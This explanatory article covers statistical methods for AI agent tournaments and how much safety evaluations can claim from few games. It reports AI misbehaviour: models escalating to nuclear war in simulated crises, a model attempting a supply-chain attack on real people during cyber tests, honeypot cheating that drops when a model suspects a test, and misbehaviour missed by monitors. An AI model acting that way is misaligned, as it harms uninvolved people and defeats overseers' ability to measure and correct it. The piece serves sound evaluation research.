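Early stopping saves few games if luck dominates each result. In 2015 the poker program Claudico lost to professionals by a huge margin, more than 9 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands, yet after 80,000 hands the result was still only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to remove much of the luck from each hand.

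The method needs a *value function*, which estimates how good each position is for the agent. Suppose the deal is equally likely to give an agent a good hand, worth about +10 chips, or a bad one, worth about −10, so the average is 0. If the agent gets the good hand and wins 12 chips, AIVAT subtracts the 10 chips of luck and records 2. If it gets the bad hand and loses 7, AIVAT adds 10 and records 3. The corrected results have the same average as the raw results of 12 and −7 but are much closer together.

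A full correction has three parts.

1. For every card dealt, add the average value over all the cards that could have come and subtract the value of the card that did.
2. Do the same for each random decision by a player whose strategy is known. If an agent bluffs 30% of the time in some position, the calculation replaces the luck of that one choice with the average over bluffing and not bluffing.
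3. Average over the other private cards that this player might have held. The opponent can't see those cards and so would have acted in the same way.

With *X* for the raw result and *v* for the value function, the first two parts give

corrected result = *X* + Σ [average of *v* over the possible events − *v* of the actual event].

Each bracket averages zero over many hands, so the correction leaves the expected result unchanged with any value function, though a poor one removes less luck. In a million hands of two-player no-limit poker, AIVAT lowered the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand, so the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands.

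This guarantee requires the researcher to fix the value function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead tuned it afterwards, on 10,000 hands between the program Pluribus and human professionals. When they tuned it to minimise the variance on those hands, all 14 players appeared to win by about twenty times a margin that poker players consider immense. They cannot all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Kim and Sandholm could also tune the function to give overwhelming evidence either that Pluribus was a winning player or that it was a losing one.

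### Combining luck correction with early stopping

AV-AIVAT applies a confidence sequence to the corrected results. It also lets the value function improve during the tournament, as long as the version used to correct each hand has learned only from earlier hands.

Li and colleagues tested the combination on the same 15 poker agents. The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating an agent's average result to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands with the raw results as with the corrected ones. Estimating it to within half a big blind took about 57 hands with the correction, and runs of up to 5,000 hands were not enough without it. At the $0.07 to $0.30 per hand that they cite for language models, 57 hands cost about $4 to $17, and 5,000 hands cost $350 to $1,500.

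The factor of 74 comes from an approximate confidence sequence, whose guarantee holds only as the number of hands grows. In the leaderboard simulation, it gave false positives for 10.4% of entries, far below 61% but about twice the stated 5%.

An exact confidence sequence saved much less, with a median factor of only 1.37. It has to allow for the largest possible result of a hand, *B*, and in the version that Li and colleagues used, the interval after *t* hands always extends at least

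4*B* ln(2/α) / *t*

on either side of the estimate. A player can lose 200 big blinds in a hand, so reaching a precision of one big blind takes about 2,950 hands, no matter how much luck the correction removes. Even this result is not fully guaranteed, because nobody has proved that a *corrected* result in this form of poker stays within 200 big blinds.

The correction also requires exact probabilities for every random event it covers. These are easy to find for cards, but the company behind a language model may not reveal how likely the model was to fold or raise. A researcher can then correct only for the cards and for any opponent with a known strategy. In Burch and colleagues' experiments, correcting for the cards alone reduced the number of hands needed by only about a third. The confidence sequences also assume that the agents don't change during the tournament, an assumption that fails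 if they remember earlier games.

Accidents in Payne's crises occur with known odds, so a researcher could remove some of the luck they add to the results. To do this, the researcher would need to estimate before the games how much an accident changes each side's chance of winning.

### Choosing the next match

A tournament can also save games by spending them where they are most useful. Game Arena does this separately for each kind of game. About every four minutes, its scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far. For each pair, it takes the estimated difference in strength, *d*, and the variance of that difference, *V*, and calculates

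*q* = Φ(|*d*| / √*V*),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A *q* of 0.5 means that the data don't show which model is stronger, and a *q* near 1 means that the order looks clear. Games against shared opponents also reduce *V*.

Each pair starts with a target of *T* games in each seat order, usually 20. The target stays the same until *q* passes 0.95, and then falls to

*T* × (1 − *x*³), where *x* = (*q* − 0.95)/0.05,

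rounded down. With *T* at 100 and *q* at 0.98, *x* is 0.6 and the target is 78. If the pair has already played 60 games, the scheduler requests 18 more. If later results lower *q*, the target rises again.

This saved 61.7% of the 384,200 games in a full schedule. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 96% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. Excluding the team games, which the scheduler overcounted, the saving was 61.9%.

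Plomecka and colleagues also replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament with 18 models and 6,120 games. The scheduler used 76% fewer games than the full tournament and ordered 1.1% of the pairs differently. Spreading the same reduced number of games evenly ordered 2.1% differently.

They warn that *q* is a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. It relies on a normal approximation, which is poor after only a few games. Even when the approximation holds, two equal models would pass 0.95 at about 10% of single checks, because either one can get lucky. The scheduler checks repeatedly, which raises the chance of passing at some point. In simulations, 99.87% of the pairs above 0.95 were in the right order, but that figure includes many lopsided pairs, so it is weak evidence about the close ones.

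### Rankings with a guarantee

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptive scheduling but also limits the chance of any wrong ordering, to 10% in most of its experiments. It ranks robot policies, the programs that control a robot, by average performance on a range of tasks.

AnyRank runs a betting test for every pair of policies and divides the permitted error among the pairs. When it settles one pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs, much as Holm's method does. It tends to choose the next trial from comparisons that have a large share of the error and in which one policy has had fewer trials than the other. Researchers can use simulations to decide which pairs start with larger shares. A bad simulation wastes trials, but the error guarantee still holds as long as the researchers fix the starting shares before the first trial.

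The ranking can be incomplete. After 5,106 evaluations of seven policies, AnyRank placed five above a sixth and the sixth above the seventh, but left the top five unordered. A Bradley-Terry model ordered all seven, but it reversed its order for two pairs among the top five between 2,450 and 5,106 evaluations.

AnyRank needed about half as many trials as a Bonferroni correction to rank four policies fully. Its advantage was much smaller in a simulation with 20 policies and at most 500 trials per policy. There, AnyRank used 9,075 trials and settled 182 of the 190 pairs, while Bonferroni used 9,220 and settled 175.

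AnyRank also relies on every policy having a single average score. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, so AnyRank can skip that comparison. When agents play each other, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so a head-to-head tournament would have to test A against C directly.

### What adaptive choices do to the estimates

Stopping early can bias the observed win rate even when the test of whether two agents differ is valid. Suppose two equal agents, A and B, play one game, then play a second only if A loses. A's observed win rate is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, for an average of 62.5%. Stopping only when an agent looks strong keeps its lucky results and gives it a chance to recover from unlucky ones. A researcher who stops early should therefore report the confidence sequence at that point,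 not just the win rate.

Adaptive scheduling can exaggerate differences in the same way. It gives more games to pairs that look close, so a pair that looks lopsided by luck gets few further games to correct the impression. Game Arena's published intervals do not account for this, because the resampling behind them treats each pair's number of games as fixed.

A different bias pulls ratings towards the middle. Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding each model to the leaderboard as if it were new. The three top-ranked models ended 61 to 71 Elo points below their ratings on the full data, and GPT-5.6 Luna, near the bottom, ended 22 points above. Replacing the random results with their expected values hardly changed these shifts, so chance was not the cause. A model's lead over an opponent varies between games, and a single overall rating can't match them all. The simulated scheduler almost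 always stopped after two games when the gap was large, so the close matchups had more influence on the rating.

More games on the same adaptive schedule would not remove this bias. If one score per agent correctly described every matchup, the schedule would mainly affect the precision of the ratings. Otherwise, the schedule also helps determine what the ratings measure. Fixing the weight of each opponent and game in advance would avoid this, provided every matchup, even a lopsided one, has enough games to estimate its result.

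## What can a safety evaluation claim from a small tournament?

Eighteen games are too few to rank three agents, but a single game can prove that an agent is capable of something dangerous. Safety claims differ greatly in how much evidence they need. From least to most demanding, the main claims are that a behavior happened, that it can happen again, that an agent does it at about a certain rate, that one agent does it more than another, and that an agent is safe enough.

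### From one incident to a claim of safety

One verified game is enough to establish that a behavior occurred. In Payne's tournament, Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of a game about an imminent first strike, and that would remain true however many other games were peaceful. But someone has to check the record to confirm that the act was deliberate, because GPT-5.2's two all-out wars resulted from accidents.

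Showing that an event can happen again takes more evidence than showing that it happened once. Gemini's one deliberate choice in 14 appearances is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 34%, so such choices could be rare or fairly common. The obvious next step is to replay the same crisis with the same model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did something similar after a real incident. During its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replications of the evaluation in which the model frequently attacked again. It also reports similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

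According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. That gives a rough rate of 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The rate applies to a hacking challenge with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so it does not estimate how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer.

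To claim that one agent misbehaves more than another, a researcher needs an interval for the difference, estimated from games in which both agents faced comparable opponents and conditions.

To call an agent "safe enough", an evaluator must name a behaviour, state a threshold for its rate and show that the upper bound on that rate is below the threshold. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, which gives an upper bound of 19% on the rate. It would pass if the threshold were 20% and fail if it were 5%. Someone has to choose the threshold on other grounds, because statistical analysis can only provide the bound.

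### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

Claude reached tactical nuclear use in 12 of its 14 appearances and GPT-5.2 in 9, and the difference has a p-value of 0.38. A 90% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 6 percentage points lower for Claude to 45 points higher, which is too wide to support a claim that the two models are equally safe.

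Two agents with identical records can still have very different true rates. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 ever chose all-out nuclear war, so the observed difference is zero and the p-value is 1. But the upper bound of 19% applies to each of them, so one might never choose it while the other would choose it in more than one crisis in ten.

An ordinary significance test assumes that two agents are equal, and a few games seldom overturn that assumption. A *non-inferiority test* starts instead from the assumption that the new agent is unacceptably worse. The researcher first chooses a margin, δ, which is the smallest increase in misbehaviour that would be unacceptable. The hypothesis to reject is

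*p*_new − *p*_old ≥ δ.

Write *d* for the observed difference and *s* for its standard error. At the 5% level, the researcher may call the new agent non-inferior if

*d* + 1.645*s* < δ.

The left side is the upper end of a 90% interval. A 90% interval leaves 5% above its upper end, so a one-sided test at the 5% level uses it rather than a 95% interval.

In this invented example, an approved agent misbehaves in 10% of its games and its successor in 12%. The margin is 5 percentage points.

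| Games per agent | Incidents, old and new | 90% interval for the increase | p-value for any difference | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 and 24 | −3.1 to 7.1 points | 0.52 | not shown |
| 800 | 80 and 96 | −0.6 to 4.6 points | 0.20 | yes |
| 2,000 | 200 and 240 | 0.4 to 3.6 points | 0.04 | yes |

With 200 games each, the difference is not significant, but the new agent could easily be 7 points worse. With 2,000 games each, the new agent is significantly worse but still non-inferior, because the difference is smaller than the margin.

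An *equivalence test* requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −δ and δ. The results from 800 and 2,000 games also pass this test. For a new model, non-inferiority is usually the right test, since it isn't a problem if the model turns out to be much safer. Equivalence is the better test for a claim that a change, such as a new harness, makes no difference in either direction.

If two agents share the same true rate *p*, the number of games each must play for 80% power in a non-inferiority test is about

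*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.645 + 0.842)²/δ².

A rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points would require 446 games per agent. In Payne's crises, the average rate of tactical nuclear use was 76%. Each model appeared 14 times, but even a generous margin of 10 points would require 226 appearances per model.

The margin is the weak point, because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the data can make almost any agent pass. A fixed margin can also let standards slip. If each of five successive models is 4 points worse than the one before, each might pass against its predecessor with a 5-point margin, but the fifth would be 20 points worse than the original. Comparing every model with the original, or with an absolute limit, prevents this. An absolute limit is also necessary when the comparison agent is itself dangerous. For example, showing that a model uses nuclear weapons no more often than Claude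 Sonnet 4 did in these crises would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

The games must also be able to reveal a difference between agents. Claude and Gemini both reached nuclear signalling in all 14 of their appearances, but this game leads nearly every player to escalate that far. Two agents may also both look harmless because the scenarios gave them no incentive to misbehave. Including an agent known to misbehave would show whether the test can detect misbehaviour.

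### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose an evaluator plays 20 games with each of 100 agents. Ten of the agents are dangerous and misbehave in 10% of games, while the other 90 misbehave in 1%. If one incident blocks an agent's release, the evaluator stops about nine of the ten dangerous agents but also blocks about 16 of the 90 safer ones. If blocking takes two incidents, only one or two of the safer agents are blocked, but about four of the dangerous ones get through. More games can reduce both errors. With 100 games per agent, and blocking at four incidents, the evaluator would stop nearly all the dangerous agents and block about two of the safer ones.

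When more games aren't possible, the choice of rule depends on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that an agent is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger. Releasing the agent has an expected cost of *qM*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*. Holding it back is better when

*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify delay. The usual 5% significance level doesn't reflect how bad each error is, so it is a poor default for a release decision. False alarms still do harm, because they delay useful systems, and people who hear many of them may start ignoring them.

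One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that the alternative rewards weak tests. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of games has a 53% chance of a clean record after six games, but only a 0.2% chance after 60. If critics must prove danger, a developer does best by playing only six games, whereas a developer who must prove safety has a reason to play more, because six can never be enough. The developer also has the model, the records and usually the money for testing.

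The case against requiring proof of safety is that nobody can prove safety in general. Ruling out a 1% rate of a single behaviour takes 299 clean games in scenarios that might provoke it, and the list of possible harms is endless. A strict rule would block every agent, including ones that would replace something worse, while a loose rule would favour large companies that can afford the games. Critics can also do unfair damage by publishing a claim that one company's agent is more dangerous than another's.

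A workable compromise is that whoever makes a claim must supply the evidence for it, and when neither side has enough evidence, the decision depends on how severe the harm could be. If the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, the developer should have to show that the upper bound on the risk is below a threshold set by someone else. If it would be minor and easy to reverse, it is reasonable to release the agent and monitor it closely for evidence of a problem.

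### What the reports of Payne's study said

Payne's paper reports a "clear performance hierarchy" in its results section but says in its limitations section that 21 games can't give robust statistical confidence in every finding. Axios and King's College London both omitted that caveat and described the 21 games as 21 scenarios. There were only seven scenarios, some of which the models played several times.

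The 95% figure needs care because it describes two different findings. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use. Also in 20 of the 21, *both* sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the King's College London headline, 95% refers to signalling, but in Payne's quotation further down the same page, it refers to tactical use. At least one side signalled in all 21 games, so the headline figure is right only for mutual signalling.

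| Published wording | Data | Wording the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Axios: Claude was the most successful model, with a 67% win rate | 8 wins in 12 games | Claude won the most games, but its true win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 86% |
| Payne: a clear performance hierarchy | 8, 6 and 4 wins | Three equal agents often produce results this uneven |
| Payne: a modest but consistent advantage for the aggressor | 10 wins in 18 games (p = 0.81) | The games give no real evidence of an advantage for either side |
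| Axios: models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games | 20 of 21 games | At least one side reached 450 on the ladder in most games (95% interval 77% to 99%) |
| Axios: opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear use | 268 nuclear-level actions | The 25% includes responses to mere threats and signals |

Payne's main text gives a de-escalation rate of 18% for actions at the tactical threshold or above, but an appendix gives 14% (4 of 28). Even "nuclear use" slightly overstates what happened in the 20 games, because the count includes threats against cities. These threats rank above a tactical strike on the ladder, but Payne notes that three of them came before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

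The broad finding that nuclear escalation was common in this simulation still holds, since even the low end of the interval is 77%, and it doesn't depend on which model was worst. The advice from King's College London that testing a model in one scenario may not be enough is also sound, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed a lot from one crisis to another, whether or not the deadline was the reason.

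### What no interval includes

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in games like the ones the researcher played, but not for mistakes in what the games measure. Playing more games doesn't correct those mistakes.

#### Roles and rules

Payne gave each side a leader with a personality. The profile of Premier Beta, one of the two leaders, calls him unpredictable and his decision style "intuitive with bravado". Some of the evidence that Gemini is "the madman" comes from passages where Gemini calls its unpredictability a tool, including one where it quotes "intuitive with bravado" from its own instructions. Payne presents another passage as an example of Gemini's thinking, but its footnote attributes it to Claude playing Premier Beta against itself.

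The role can't be the whole explanation, because every model played both leaders. Payne found that Gemini used unpredictability as a deliberate strategy on 29% of its turns, Claude on 14% and GPT-5.2 on none. Swapping the two personality descriptions while keeping the armies the same would show how much of the "madman" behavior comes from the model rather than the prompt.

The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* objects that the models were only following the rules of a zero-sum game with no reward for making peace. Payne's appendices support much of this. The game gives no reward for the population's survival. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so any concession tends to lose territory. Until one side has crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, threats against cities count for no more than a much milder threat, so an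 agent that wants its threats to count has a reason to cross that threshold.

This makes it less surprising that no model ever made a concession, and the 95% figure might be far lower in a game where both sides lost points for nuclear use. But the rules didn't force escalation, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under them without going beyond signalling. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the absolute rates because all three played under the same rules, but a different scoring system could also change how the models rank.

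#### New versions

A result applies only to the model version that was tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. Even precise estimates of Fable 5.1's cheating rate and of how the sentence changed it would have been a poor guide to Fable 5.2. peralice calls the findings tentative, and these figures come from one environment.

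#### Models that suspect a test

Fable 5.2's response to that sentence is a serious problem for safety evaluations, because a model that behaves better when it thinks somebody is testing it will look safer than it is. Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share *t* of its games and misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and rate *b* when it doesn't. The tournament then estimates

*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*.

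If *t* is 96%, *a* is 1% and *b* is 20%, the result is 1.8%. A tournament of a million games would give a very narrow interval around 1.8%, even if the agent misbehaved 20% of the time in real use, where it had no reason to suspect a test.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. At that rate, an evaluator who analysed only the runs with no sign of suspicion would keep about 4 games in every 100. If none of those four games showed unsafe behaviour, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour would still be 53%. The model may also have suspected a test in those games without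 writing it down.

An agent may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness influencing a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evaluators can measure this as peralice did, by running the same games with and without a cue that the agents are being tested. If the cue affects one agent more than another, that difference is an interaction, and estimating it takes a large number of games.

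Suspicion could also make an agent look *worse*. Payne's crises have invented states and leaders called Alpha and Beta, and a model that recognises a game may launch missiles when it would never advise a real government to do so. This justifies caution about the 95%, but not dismissing it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

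#### Misbehaviour that nobody detects

Evaluators increasingly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. If the monitor misses cases, the count is too low. UK AISI handles this well in its reporting on cheating by describing its figures as lower-bound estimates of *detected* attempts.

Comparisons between models can also mislead if the monitor misses more misbehaviour in one model than in the other. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of 1,000 games, and the monitor catches 90% of the older model's cases but only 60% of the newer one's. The detected rates are 9% and 6%, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the newer model looks significantly safer only because it is harder to catch. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's warning, that some properties that make models monitorable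 are weakening faster than they expected. Evaluators who report a fall in detected misbehaviour from one model to the next should therefore also estimate how much the monitor misses for each model, for example by having people check a random sample of games.

### How to report the results

Official guidance on evaluation statistics is recent and mostly concerns question-and-answer benchmarks. NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* on 17 February 2026, the same date as Payne's paper. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, it addresses evaluators' failure to state their assumptions, distinguish between measures of performance and quantify uncertainty properly. Keller and colleagues recommend explicit statistical models that show where the variation in scores comes from. For a tournament, that means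 separating differences between agents from differences between opponents, scenarios and repeated games.

A second NIST document, still a draft in March 2026, covers the whole process of running a benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and divided into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. All three stages apply to tournaments. The objective should name the target quantity and any safety threshold, and the report should give raw counts as well as percentages.

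A results paragraph for Payne's tournament could have looked like this:

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview played 18 games against one another, six per pair, in seven invented nuclear crises. Claude won 8 of its 12 games (67%, 95% Wilson interval 39% to 86%), GPT-5.2 won 6 (50%, 25% to 75%) and Gemini won 4 (33%, 14% to 61%). These results do not establish an order of strength. In 20 of 21 games, including one self-play game per model, at least one side reached 450 or higher on our escalation ladder (95%, 77% to 99%), under rules that award territory to the side that escalates further. Against other models, GPT-5.2 reached that level in 1 of 4 games without a deadline and 8 of 8 with one (p = 0.018, uncorrected). We did not choose this comparison in advance, and no scenario appeared both with and without a deadline, so we treat it as a lead for further testing. Our intervals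 assume that games are independent and do not apply to other scenarios, prompts, rules or model versions. We did not test whether the models behaved differently because they recognised that the crises were simulated.
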